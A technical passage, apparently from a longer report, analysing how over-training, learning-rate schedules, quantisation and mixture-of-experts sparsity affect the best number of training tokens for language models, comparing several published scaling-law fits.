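To find the cause, the team trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The more text a model had trained on, the more the same noise harmed it. As training lengthened, loss after adding the noise first fell, because the gains from training outweighed this growing sensitivity, and then rose as the sensitivity became the larger effect. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Smaller learning rates delayed the rise in loss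 but could also limit how much the model learned from the fine-tuning examples.

Later work suggests that the learning rate during pre-training explains a large part of this effect. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of a run because this lowers the final loss. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the reduction leaves the model sharper, meaning that its loss rises more steeply when its parameters change. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates. Among models that had learned the new examples equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates had kept more of their earlier abilities.

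Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models without reducing the learning rate. Their models with 1 and 8 billion parameters finished pre-training with losses 0.07 and 0.13 higher than under the best conventional schedule, but their average scores after fine-tuning were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens also showed the advantage, at a ratio of tokens to parameters near the point where OLMo-1B began to decline.

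The learning rate does not fully explain the growth in sensitivity. Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in all of their small training runs, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that models become sharper in the direction of fine-tuning as they train on more text. In its experiments, a higher peak learning rate reduced the problem, as did an optimisation method that steers training towards flatter regions.

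Changing the fine-tuning stage can also help. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) moved gradually from the pre-training objective to the fine-tuning one instead of switching at once. With the same OLMo-1B model, the best overall result on one of two instruction datasets came from the final, most over-trained copy. The decline that Springer and colleagues found therefore depends on how a developer trains and adapts the model, so 2,500 tokens per parameter is not a fixed ceiling.

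Roberts and colleagues tested whether their conclusion held after fine-tuning their models on the three sets of science questions. The optimal ratio fell somewhat but stayed well above the Chinchilla value. On SciQ, the best over-trained model scored 56.1% after standard fine-tuning, compared with 29.0% for the Chinchilla-optimal one. When the team trained only on the answers, the gap was smaller, with scores of 66.8% and 57.6%.

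Quantisation matters particularly here, because developers over-train small models to make them cheap to run and often quantise them for the same reason. The dollar estimates of Sardana and colleagues assume 8-bit parameters with no loss of quality. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) gives a formula for the loss that quantisation adds:

δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_post)

P is the number of bits kept, and the other constants come from the fit. The damage grows with the number of training tokens, shrinks with model size and rises exponentially as bits are removed. At a high enough ratio of tokens to parameters, further training would harm the quantised model more than it improved the original.

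Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the number of training tokens is the main cause of quantisation damage. They quantised saved copies of openly released models with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage rose early, stayed nearly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the developers began to reduce the rate.

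The team then trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at several points. The finished models showed similar damage regardless of how much text they were trained on. When the team repeated the 2024 experiments with the original schedule, damage grew noticeably with the number of training tokens. When they instead kept the learning rate constant and then lowered it over a short period, damage held steady in a 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter one. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that averaging the parameters of several copies of a model reduced the damage.

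## Why does a sparse model call for more tokens than a dense one at the same compute?

Developers over-train a dense model to make it cheaper to run, and accept a higher training bill in return. A sparse model calls for more tokens even when training compute is the only concern. Idle experts improve the model's predictions without adding to the computation for each token. This reduces the loss from having too few parameters, so having too little text becomes the larger problem, and the best split of compute shifts towards text.

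### How a router picks experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts replace the feed-forward network, the part of an ordinary layer that processes each token separately. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes how a router scores every expert for each token, and how the layer then sends the token to the K experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token. In a layer with 128 experts and K = 4, each token goes to four experts, but different tokens may go to different ones, so a batch of text can use all 128.

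Attention and any shared experts run for every token, so the share of idle parameters is smaller than the share of idle experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ant Group's Ling-mini-beta model. For each token, its expert layers use 13 of 385 experts, or 3.4%, while the whole model uses 0.855 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters, or 4.9%. Ratios such as 1:32 below count experts unless the text says otherwise.

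### One law, two answers

Suppose that a sparse model predicts as well as a dense model with m times its active parameters. The Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + A/(mN)^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of active parameters. If idle experts contributed nothing, m would be 1. If they were worth as much as parameters that every token uses, m would equal the ratio of total to active parameters. Experiments put it in between. Tian and colleagues kept the computation per token fixed while they enlarged the pool from 2 experts to 256, and loss kept falling until each token used only 0.8% of the experts.

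Training the equivalent dense model, which has mN parameters, on D tokens would take 6(mN)D FLOPs, or m times the sparse model's compute C. A sparse model trained with compute C therefore reaches the same loss as a dense model trained on the same tokens with compute mC.

At equal compute, the sparse model's best token count equals that of a dense model with m times the budget. The best D for a dense model grows as C^(α/(α+β)), so the sparse model trains on m^(α/(α+β)) times as many tokens. Because the product of N and D is fixed, its active parameters fall by the same factor, and tokens per active parameter rise by a factor of m^(2α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, tokens rise by a factor of √m and tokens per active parameter by a factor of m. For dense models, the measured exponent for D ranges from 0.46 in the experiments of Tian and colleagues to 0.51 in DeepMind's, so with m = 6 the sparse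 model trains on 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

The sparse model reaches the same loss as a dense model that has m times as many active parameters and trains on the same number of tokens, D. At equal loss, then, the sparse model reduces compute by a factor of m but needs just as many tokens, whatever the values of α and β.

The table applies the law to a dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs at 20 tokens per parameter, with equal exponents.

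| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 20 |
| Sparse, m = 3, equal compute | 10²⁶ | 530 billion | 32 trillion | 60 |
| Sparse, m = 6, equal compute | 10²⁶ | 370 billion | 45 trillion | 120 |
| Sparse, m = 3, equal loss | 3.3×10²⁵ | 300 billion | 18 trillion | 60 |
| Sparse, m = 6, equal loss | 1.7×10²⁵ | 150 billion | 18 trillion | 120 |

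The ratio of tokens to active parameters is the same in both comparisons, so it alone doesn't show whether a sparse model uses more text than the dense model it replaces.

Most of the improvement at equal compute comes from the experts rather than the extra text. If both exponents are 0.35 and the dense model's size and data penalties are each 1, adding idle experts worth m = 4 without changing active parameters or tokens cuts the size penalty to 0.62 and the total from 2 to 1.62. Halving the active parameters and doubling the tokens then makes both penalties 0.78, for a total of 1.57. About nine tenths of the gain therefore comes from adding the experts. Doubling the tokens makes the best use of the compute, but a developer who keeps the original token count loses little.

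The derivation assumes that sparsity affects only the size penalty, by shrinking the constant A. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives this some theoretical support by identifying conditions in which more experts mainly change a scaling law's constants and not its exponents. But sparsity might also change B. If each token goes to 4 of 128 experts, an average expert processes about 3% of the text. If that makes the model learn less from each token, B would rise, and a sparse model would need more text than a dense one even at equal loss.

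The value of m also isn't constant, so a single value can describe only a limited range of runs. Ludziejewski and colleagues build their law on earlier findings that the benefit of experts shrinks as active parameters increase at a fixed number of tokens, and grows as tokens increase at a fixed model size.

### What Apple's experiments found

The most direct test is *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar et al., 2025), in which a team at Apple ran isoFLOP experiments with sparsity as an extra variable. At each of five compute budgets from 3×10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs, the team trained models of different sizes with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 or 98% of the experts idle. The text came from RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The conference abstract describes sparsity as a share of parameters, but in the experiments it is the share of experts that are idle.

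For each of five compute budgets, the team fitted a surface that gives loss as a function of total parameters and sparsity, then used it to find the best model size at each level of sparsity. At every budget, as sparsity rose, the best total size grew, the best number of active parameters fell, and the lowest achievable loss fell. Separate parabolas for each budget and level of sparsity showed the same pattern, so the shape of the fitted surface did not create it. The team also checked that 6ND, where N is active parameters and D is training tokens, is close to a fuller count of operations for sparse models. At a fixed budget, the fall in active parameters therefore brings a matching rise in tokens.

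Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), at Amazon, found the same three trends in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. Their models had 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, and they defined sparsity in terms of parameters. At 6×10²⁰ FLOPs, with each expert a quarter of the width of an ordinary feed-forward network, the best token count under their fitted law roughly doubles, from 105 to 207 billion, as sparsity rises from 50% to 95%. These optima are about 110 and 430 tokens per active parameter, but their training runs stopped at 70, so their work supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

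Tian and colleagues estimated the best token counts and the compute multiplier in separate experiments, so their results can be used to check the square-root rule. They fitted the best split for dense models and for a sparse design that picks 4 of 64 experts and adds a shared one. At 3×10²⁰ FLOPs, the top of their range, the fits give the sparse design 1.6 times as many tokens as the dense one. Their formula for the compute multiplier, which they call efficiency leverage, gives about 2.8 for this design and budget. The square root of 2.8 is 1.7, close to the fitted 1.6. The 2.8 is uncertain because the paper doesn't state the bases of the formula's logarithms. The calculation assumes base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, and these bases reproduce the paper's prediction of a multiplier just above 7 for a sparser design at 10²² FLOPs.

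### Does the extra text disappear at equal loss?

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the Apple results that a compute-optimal model with 1:8 sparsity uses about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one, and a model with 1:32 sparsity about six times as many. Nesov has also compared sparse runs in the Apple plots with dense runs that reached the same loss on a larger compute budget. From these he estimates a compute multiplier of about 3 at 1:8 and 6 to 7 at 1:32.

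He combines these readings to argue that sparse and dense models need the same amount of text to reach the same loss. At 1:32, the best number of active parameters is about 2.5 times smaller than for a dense model with the same compute, so the sparse model trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. But it needs only a sixth of the compute to match the dense model's loss. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, cutting compute sixfold cuts tokens by a factor of √6, or 2.45, which nearly cancels the 2.5-fold increase.

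The Apple team trained models with 95% of the experts idle. At that level and 10²¹ FLOPs, Nesov reads the best active size as 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 2.9 billion for a dense model, so the sparse model uses 2.2 times as many tokens for the same compute. The team did not train models at 1:8 or 1:32 (about 87% and 97% idle experts). Nesov interpolated the figures for those levels, and for the 2.5 figure he also drew on results at smaller budgets.

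The equation that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their compute-optimal runs allows a second estimate. With N as total parameters and S as the share of idle experts, it is

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ)

The table shows the results of solving it for the best N and D at each level of sparsity, where 1−S is the share of active parameters. The equal-compute columns are for 10²¹ FLOPs, and the equal-loss columns are for models that match the loss of the best dense model at that budget. Token counts are relative to the dense model's.

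| Experts used | Compute multiplier, from plots | Compute multiplier, from equation | Tokens at equal compute, from plots | Tokens at equal compute, from equation | Tokens at equal loss, from plots | Tokens at equal loss, from equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:8 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.0× | 0.8× |
| 1:20 | – | 7 | 2.2× | 1.4× | – | 0.75× |
| 1:32 | 6–7 | 9 | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.0× | 0.7× |

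Compared with the simple law with m, the equation gives a smaller increase in tokens at equal compute and even a modest saving at equal loss. The difference comes from its fourth term. Because the fitted λ is negative, this term lowers the loss as sparsity rises, whatever the model's size or the amount of text. In the simple law, which has no such term, sparsity can only reduce the size penalty.

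The values in both columns are approximate. Nesov read his from plotted curves, whose minima come from parabola fits like the one that misplaced the optimum for Llama 3. The equation fits the data behind it well but explains only 68% of the variation in the held-out runs, which had 98% idle experts. It also assumes that the share of active experts equals the share of active parameters, which is only roughly true. A fair reading is that at 10²¹ FLOPs, a model with 95% idle experts calls for 1.4 to 2.2 times as many tokens as a dense model at the same compute. The two methods agree better on the other comparison, since neither shows a sparse model needing more text than a dense one to reach the same loss.

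Nesov's example is the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. He describes it as compute-optimal at 15 trillion tokens, or 40 per parameter, which takes about 4×10²⁵ FLOPs. He estimates that a sparse model at 1:32 would reach the same loss on the same 15 trillion tokens with 70 billion active parameters out of 2 trillion in total. It would use 6×10²⁴ FLOPs and train on about 220 tokens per active parameter. If a developer spent the full 4×10²⁵ FLOPs on the sparse design, the square-root rule would give about 165 billion active parameters and 37 trillion tokens.

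The example applies a multiplier, m, measured at up to 10²¹ FLOPs to a run 40,000 times larger, so it depends more on how m changes with scale than on whether 40 tokens per parameter was the right ratio for Llama 3. Under the law, a sparse model with N active parameters matches a dense one with mN parameters whenever both train on the same number of tokens, even if that number isn't optimal. A lower optimal ratio for dense models would therefore change only how we describe the sparse model. If that ratio were 16 tokens per parameter, as in the refit by Czech and colleagues, the best sparse ratio would be nearer 100 than 220, and both models in the example would be over-trained.

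### Two models, the same trillion tokens

Tian and colleagues tested the equal-data half of the argument with larger models. Their formula predicted a compute multiplier above 7 for Ling-mini-beta's design, so they compared Ling-mini-beta with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters, about seven times its active parameter count. They trained both on the same 1 trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese. By C = 6ND, the sparse model used about 5×10²¹ FLOPs and the dense one 3.7×10²².

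The models finished with losses about 0.01 apart. The sparse model averaged 45.5 across the team's benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense one. The paper's reported saving of "over 7x" is the ratio of the two active sizes, which the team chose in advance. The experiment tested whether the losses would match at that ratio, and they nearly did. The paper is inconsistent about which model's loss was lower. Under the Chinchilla law with DeepMind's constants, a loss difference of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to a difference of about 15% in model size, so the result fits a value of m from about 6 to 8.

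Neither model was compute-optimal. The dense one trained on 164 tokens per parameter and the sparse one on about 1,170 per active parameter. If the best ratio is 20 for the dense design and seven times higher for the sparse one, both models were over-trained by a factor of about eight, and the sevenfold multiplier should carry over to compute-optimal models. Tian and colleagues argue that some earlier comparisons on fixed datasets understated the benefit of experts because the sparse models were under-trained, and a trillion tokens was enough to avoid that.

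In the training curves, the dense model learned faster at first and the sparse one caught up later, whereas a constant m would have given them equal losses throughout. The sparse model's later gain agrees with the earlier finding that the benefit of experts grows with tokens. On a much smaller dataset, the same sparse model would probably have matched a smaller dense one. One pair of models is also too little evidence to establish how m varies with the design, and both models came from the team whose formula was being tested.

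Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal ability. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same loss and found that sparse and dense ones did about equally well on most kinds of task, but the sparser models did worse at reading comprehension. They suggest this may be because sparser models do less computation per token. In the Ling pair, by contrast, the sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, scored higher than the dense one on two reading-comprehension tests (an average of 71.6 to 69.2) but much lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 to 48.0). A developer who needs a sparse model to match a dense one on tasks like those in BBH may have to train it to a lower loss, which takes more text, or give it more active parameters.

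### More text or more memory

Over-training and sparsity both raise the number of tokens per active parameter, but at equal loss they differ in the compute and memory they require. An over-trained dense model needs more text and more training compute, but less compute to serve users. A sparse model needs less compute for both training and use, but more memory, because the hardware has to hold every expert even though each token uses only a few. The table compares designs that reach the same loss as a compute-optimal dense model. It assumes the simplified law with exponents of 0.35 and a sparse model with m = 6 that uses 1 in 32 of its parameters per token.

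| Design | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token served | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, half the size | 2.5× | 1.25× | 0.5× | 0.5× |
| Sparse | 1× | 0.17× | 0.17× | 5.3× |
| Sparse, with half the active parameters | 2.5× | 0.21× | 0.08× | 2.7× |

The model in the last row is both sparse and over-trained. Sparsity multiplies the ratio of tokens to active parameters by 6 and over-training multiplies it by 5, so the model trains on 30 times as many tokens per active parameter as the compute-optimal dense model. At equal loss, it trains on 2.5 times as much text as the dense model, and the whole increase comes from over-training. At equal compute, it trains on √30, or about 5.5, times as much.

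In Nesov's Llama example, the sparse model has about five times as many parameters as the dense one. At two bytes per parameter, the sparse model's parameters take up 4 terabytes and the dense model's take up 0.8, and training requires more memory than that. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a developer would need 29 of them just to store the sparse model's parameters and 6 to store the dense model's.

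Spreading experts over many chips also slows training, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. Sarkar and colleagues estimated this slowdown with a performance model that they checked against real training runs. On 512 chips, their sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as their least sparse one. A developer with a fixed amount of chip time would have about 40% less compute for the sparse model. If m were 6, the sparse model would train on about 1.9 times as many tokens as a dense one, instead of 2.4 times.

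Memory can also limit how sparse the best model is. When Abnar and colleagues fixed both total parameters and compute, more sparsity helped only up to a point, because it left fewer parameters active. At most compute budgets, models with fewer than about 500 million total parameters did best with no idle experts. A developer who can't store a larger model therefore has less to gain from sparsity and less reason to train on the extra text that goes with it.

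## Does the extra token demand of sparse models grow or shrink in larger runs?

Under the square-root rule, a sparse model trains on √m times as many tokens as a dense one at equal compute, where m is the compute multiplier. That factor stays the same in larger runs only if m does and sparsity leaves the exponents of the scaling law unchanged. Three teams have published fits that give the best token count for sparse models at any amount of compute. Extrapolated to a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, these fits imply between 0.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens as for a dense model.

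The largest run used in any of these fits took 8×10²⁰ FLOPs, so 10²⁶ FLOPs is more than 100,000 times larger than anything in the data. The ratios in the table are calculated from each team's published constants.

| | Ludziejewski and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse design | 1 of 32 experts | 4 of 64 experts, plus a shared one | 95% of parameters idle |
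| Largest run in the fit (FLOPs) | 5×10²⁰ (3×10¹⁹ with 32 experts) | 3×10²⁰ | 8×10²⁰ |
| Training text | Educational web pages | Web text, code and books, mostly English and Chinese | English web text |
| Growth of best token count, dense | C^0.48 | C^0.46 | C^0.34 |
| Growth of best token count, sparse | C^0.37 | C^0.49 | C^0.34 |
| Sparse tokens relative to dense, 10²⁰ FLOPs | 2.6× | 1.5× | 2.4× |
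| 10²² FLOPs | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.5× |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 0.9× | 2.1× | 2.5× |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 0.6× | 2.4× | 2.6× |

The fits also give different absolute token counts. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the best token count for the sparse design is about 4 trillion under Ludziejewski and colleagues' fit, 12 trillion under Amazon's, and 17 or 30 trillion under Tian's, depending on how Tian's team measured compute.

### A fit in which the extra demand disappears

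Ludziejewski and colleagues trained over 280 models with 1 to 32 experts. For any fixed number of experts, their law has the Chinchilla form, but all four constants in the size and data terms change with that number. Going from a dense model to one with 32 experts lowers the size coefficient A from 30 to 17 and the size exponent α from 0.182 to 0.156, and raises the data coefficient B from 54 to 235 and the data exponent β from 0.197 to 0.265.

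The sparse model's higher B makes the penalty for too little text larger, so in small runs it trains on more tokens than the dense model. Its higher β makes that penalty shrink faster as text is added, so the benefit of extra text diminishes sooner. The best token count grows as C^(α/(α+β)), which is C^0.48 for the dense model and C^0.37 for the sparse one. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the ratio of sparse to dense tokens by about 22%. The ratio is 2.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 2.0 at 10²¹ and 1.5 at 10²², and it reaches 1 at about 5×10²³. Beyond that, the sparse model would train on fewer tokens than the dense one. The curves for 2, 4, 8 and 16 experts cross the dense curve between 6×10²³ and 10²⁴.

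Any two power laws with different exponents cross somewhere, and the crossing point is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. If the ratio at 10²⁰ FLOPs were still 2.6 but the gap were half as wide, the crossing would move from 5×10²³ to about 3×10²⁷ FLOPs, well past current frontier runs.

The evidence for the gap also comes from small models. The team's largest run with 32 experts had 321 million active parameters and 16 billion tokens, or 3×10¹⁹ FLOPs, so even the ratio at 10²⁰ FLOPs is an extrapolation for that design. The crossing is at more than 16,000 times the compute of that run. Within the tested range, the law works well. On the 30 runs with the lowest loss, which the team held out, its typical error was 0.0039, slightly lower than the 0.0041 from separate Chinchilla laws for each number of experts. This is good evidence that the formula summarizes the experiments well,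 but it doesn't establish that the exponents hold at four orders of magnitude more compute.

Experts save more compute in larger runs, even though the token ratio shrinks. Solving the law for models with equal loss gives a 32-expert model a compute multiplier of 2.8 when the dense model uses 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.3 at 10²² and 4.7 at 10²⁶. Under the square-root rule, a rising multiplier would raise the token ratio, but here the ratio falls because sparsity changes the exponents as well as the constant A.

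### A fit in which it slowly grows

Dividing the best token count that Tian and colleagues fitted for their sparse design by the one for dense models gives

D_sparse/D_dense = 0.342 × C^0.0327

In the training runs, the ratio rises from about 1.3 at 3×10¹⁷ FLOPs to 1.6 at 3×10²⁰. Extrapolating gives 1.8 at 10²² and 2.4 at 10²⁶. Even if the trend holds that far, the 10,000-fold increase in compute between those last two points raises the ratio by only about a third.

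The paper is not fully clear about what C includes. Its main text defines compute per token from a single forward pass, while an appendix counts training as three forward passes. If the fits leave out the backward pass, C in the formula is a third of the training budget. The ratio then falls by less than 4%, because C has a small exponent in it, but the sparse model's token count at 10²⁶ FLOPs falls from 30 to 17 trillion.

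The team's work on compute multipliers supports a slow rise in extra token demand as runs get larger. Under their formula, the multiplier for the design in the allocation experiment grows roughly as C^0.08, if the logarithms have the bases assumed earlier. By the square-root rule, the token ratio should grow as about C^0.04, close to the fitted C^0.033. Abnar and colleagues also reported that the best number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets, which means more extra tokens in larger runs.

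However, 0.033 is a small difference between two measured exponents. Even for dense models alone, DeepMind's and Ant Group's exponents differ by 0.05. A modest error in either of Tian's fits could flatten or reverse the trend. The allocation experiment also tested only one sparse design, with about 8% of its experts active.

### A fit in which it barely changes

Sarkar and colleagues fitted 150 runs, nearly all with at least half of the parameters idle. Their law has a size term based on total parameters, a data term, a term that depends on sparsity alone, and one that combines sparsity, size and the width of the experts. The main effect on token demand comes from the size and data terms:

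a/N_total^α + b/D^β

If a model has N active parameters and a share S of its parameters is idle, its total parameter count is N_total = N/(1−S). This is the simple law with m = 1/(1−S), which is 20 at 95% sparsity. At equal compute, the best token count is therefore (1−S)^(−α/(α+β)) times that of a dense model.

With the fitted values α = 0.105 and β = 0.207, the exponent on 1−S is −0.34, so a model with 95% of its parameters idle would train on 2.7 times as many tokens as a dense one at any budget. The combined term lowers this multiple to between 2.4 and 2.6, because it penalises sparsity most in small models and so favours somewhat more active parameters.

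An idle parameter counts as much as an active one in the size term. The other terms subtract part of the benefit but barely change the split between parameters and text.

The value of α is poorly determined. Sarkar and colleagues ran the fitting procedure from 400 starting points, and many combinations of constants described the runs almost equally well. They think the data identify only β and the exponent for expert width. If α were 0.2 instead of 0.105 and β stayed the same, the ratio at 95% sparsity would be 4.4 instead of 2.7.

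The choice of training runs probably contributed to this problem. The team set the number of tokens partly according to the model's depth and width. Its 8-layer models trained on 3 to 8 billion tokens and its 16-layer models on 28 to 56 billion, which makes the effect of model size harder to separate from the effect of more text. At 95% sparsity, the fitted optimum is about 750 tokens per active parameter at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 9 at 10²⁶, both outside the tested range of 11 to 70.

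### Why the fits disagree

The choice of formula determines much of the answer before any data are fitted. Amazon's law has the same exponents at every level of sparsity, so its token ratio can hardly change with compute. In the law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the exponents vary with the number of experts, which produces a trend unless the changes cancel. Tian's two separate power laws allow a trend in either direction but don't explain it. None of the three papers tests its formula against the others' on how the best token count changes with scale.

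The experts also differ. Ludziejewski and colleagues used experts as wide as an ordinary feed-forward network and sent each token to one of them. During training, each expert could process only a limited number of tokens per batch, and the layer dropped any excess. A sparse model that drops tokens learns less from the same text than one that processes them all, which may explain part of the high ratio in small runs. The team expects narrower experts and a method that drops no tokens to increase the benefits of sparsity.

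Tian's allocation experiment used experts as wide as the model's internal width, but the team later found the best results with experts about a sixth of that width. Under the team's formula, the narrower experts raise the compute multiplier by about 28%. By the square-root rule, this would add roughly 13% to the token count, so the 1.5 to 2.4 in the table may be somewhat low for a modern design.

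Training settings are another source of disagreement. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that sparse models need lower learning rates, and their rule makes the rate 58% lower for 32 experts than for a dense model with the same active parameters. When they left the number of experts out, the rule gave clearly worse rates for 32 experts. Sarkar and colleagues, by contrast, set the rate from compute alone and found no remaining dependence on sparsity in their pilot runs. Tian and colleagues tuned learning rate and batch size to the compute budget and found that sparse models train better with larger batches, because each expert learns from only part of a batch. A setting that suits one design better at small budgets than at large ones would bias the fitted trend.

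The studies also trained on different text. Ludziejewski and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered collection of educational web pages. About a quarter of Ant Group's text was computer code, and Amazon used the English part of mC4, a less heavily filtered web collection. A model learns at different rates from each, so there is no reason to expect the studies to find the same data exponent.

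Amazon's later validation runs reached about 15 times the largest budget in its fit, but they don't resolve the dispute. The team trained four designs to see whether their ranking matched the predictions. It would have needed to train several sizes of each design at the same budget to measure the best token count.

Between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs, in or near the range of the experiments, sparse models need 1.5 to 2.6 times as many tokens as dense models, according to the three fits. The reversal at larger budgets has the weakest support because it depends on a wide gap in exponents and on sparse runs no larger than 3×10¹⁹ FLOPs. The growth in Tian's fit is gentler but also uncertain. For forecasting frontier runs, assuming a constant ratio of about 2 is more defensible than extending any one trend.

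### The effect at equal loss

Tian's formulas are consistent with the earlier estimate that sparse and dense models need about the same amount of text to reach equal loss. By these formulas, the sparse design needs 0.9 to 1.0 times as many tokens as the dense one at both 3×10²⁰ and 10²⁶ FLOPs, because its growing compute multiplier offsets the growing token ratio at equal compute.

The law of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives a less even result, in which the extra token demand shrinks in larger runs. With only 3.6×10¹⁹ FLOPs, a model with 32 experts matches the loss of their best dense model at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but it needs 17 billion tokens, 1.8 times as many as the dense model. The ratio falls to 1.3 when the dense model is trained with 10²¹ FLOPs, 1.0 at 10²² and 0.3 at 10²⁶.

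The 1.8 figure deserves more weight than the 0.3 because the sparse run it describes is only slightly larger than the largest one the team trained. It is evidence that a small sparse model can need substantially more text than a dense one even at equal loss, at least with wide experts that drop some tokens. The large saving at 10²⁶ comes from the same distant extrapolation as the crossing point.

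### Will larger runs use sparser models?

The ratios so far compare different budgets for the same model design. Token demand could also grow if larger budgets led developers to choose sparser designs. With Amazon's exponent of −0.34, raising the share of idle parameters from 95% to 98% would increase the best token count by about a third at the same compute.

Developers would keep adding experts if only loss and FLOPs mattered, but hardware limits how many they can use. Sarkar and colleagues found that the sparsest models in their data, with about 98% of parameters idle, had the lowest predicted loss at every budget. Ludziejewski and colleagues also found that more experts always helped once they adjusted model size and tokens to match. Amazon's team does not expect the benefit of greater sparsity to continue up to 100%, but its data show no turning point.

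Memory is the most direct constraint on the number of experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number for a model that must fit in a particular device's memory, including the space it needs to keep track of 16,000 tokens while generating text. A result of 1 means that a dense model is best.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB (one consumer chip) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
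|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

With a fixed amount of memory, the best number of experts falls as the training budget grows. The best sparse model fits easily at small budgets but would be too big at larger ones. When memory limits how many parameters a model can store, it is better to use more of them on every token. A developer who spreads a model over hundreds of chips has a much looser memory limit, so the table applies mainly to models meant for small machines.

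Sparse models can demand more text even when memory limits their total size. Ludziejewski and colleagues compared models with the same total size, 1.1 billion parameters, and the same training compute. Models with 2 and 4 experts used 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model, so they trained on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. They reached a lower loss over a range of compute budgets, even when the dense model was already over-trained. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a model with E experts, for E up to eight, beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. By that rule, a 4-expert model replacing a dense one trained on 8 billion tokens would need 32 billion.

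Chips also work less efficiently on sparse models. If each token in a batch of T tokens uses K of a layer's E experts, each expert receives TK/E tokens on average. With 8,192 tokens and two experts per token, that is 512 tokens per expert with 32 experts, but only 171 with 96. Chips run fastest on large matrix multiplications, and adding experts splits the work into smaller ones. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating these small operations as a single large one could overstate efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

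Communication between chips also slows training. Amazon's machines each contained eight Nvidia B200 chips with fast connections between them. In the team's tests, throughput rose as experts were spread over more chips, up to the eight in one machine, but fell at 16 because tokens then had to travel over the slower network between machines. Narrower experts reduced efficiency further. In Amazon's performance model, designs with experts an eighth of the usual width typically used about 8% of the chips' peak speed for useful computation, while the better designs with half-width experts used 13 to 20%.

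### The best sparsity for a fixed cluster

Sarkar and colleagues combined their scaling law with this performance model to find the design with the lowest loss for a given cluster and training time. In one example, a developer has 32 chips for five days and wants to use 3.3×10²¹ FLOPs. The chips must run at about 11% of their peak speed to do this, and designs with more than 96% of their parameters idle are too slow. When the team let each design train on as many tokens as it could process in the available time, the best design had an intermediate sparsity. Its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design, which had 98.5% of its parameters idle.

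For 256 chips and 20 days, the best model found in the search had 14.5 billion active parameters, about 330 billion in total, and 95.6% sparsity. It would train on 1.42 trillion tokens, or 98 per active parameter, using 1.2×10²³ FLOPs. Another design, with fewer and wider experts, could have used 1.9×10²³ FLOPs in the same period but had a higher predicted loss. Sparsity was therefore worth some loss of speed, within limits.

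The team repeated the search for training periods of 10 to 40 days and clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips. The best sparsity stayed between 91.5% and 96.3%, with no consistent trend as the budget grew. The best number of active parameters did increase with cluster size, up to 58 billion.

These results depend on the same uncertain scaling law, and the 256-chip example applies it at 150 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. The team's search did not account for the uncertainty in the law's constants. It also covered only designs with 40 to 150 tokens per active parameter, so it could not have selected a much more over-trained one.

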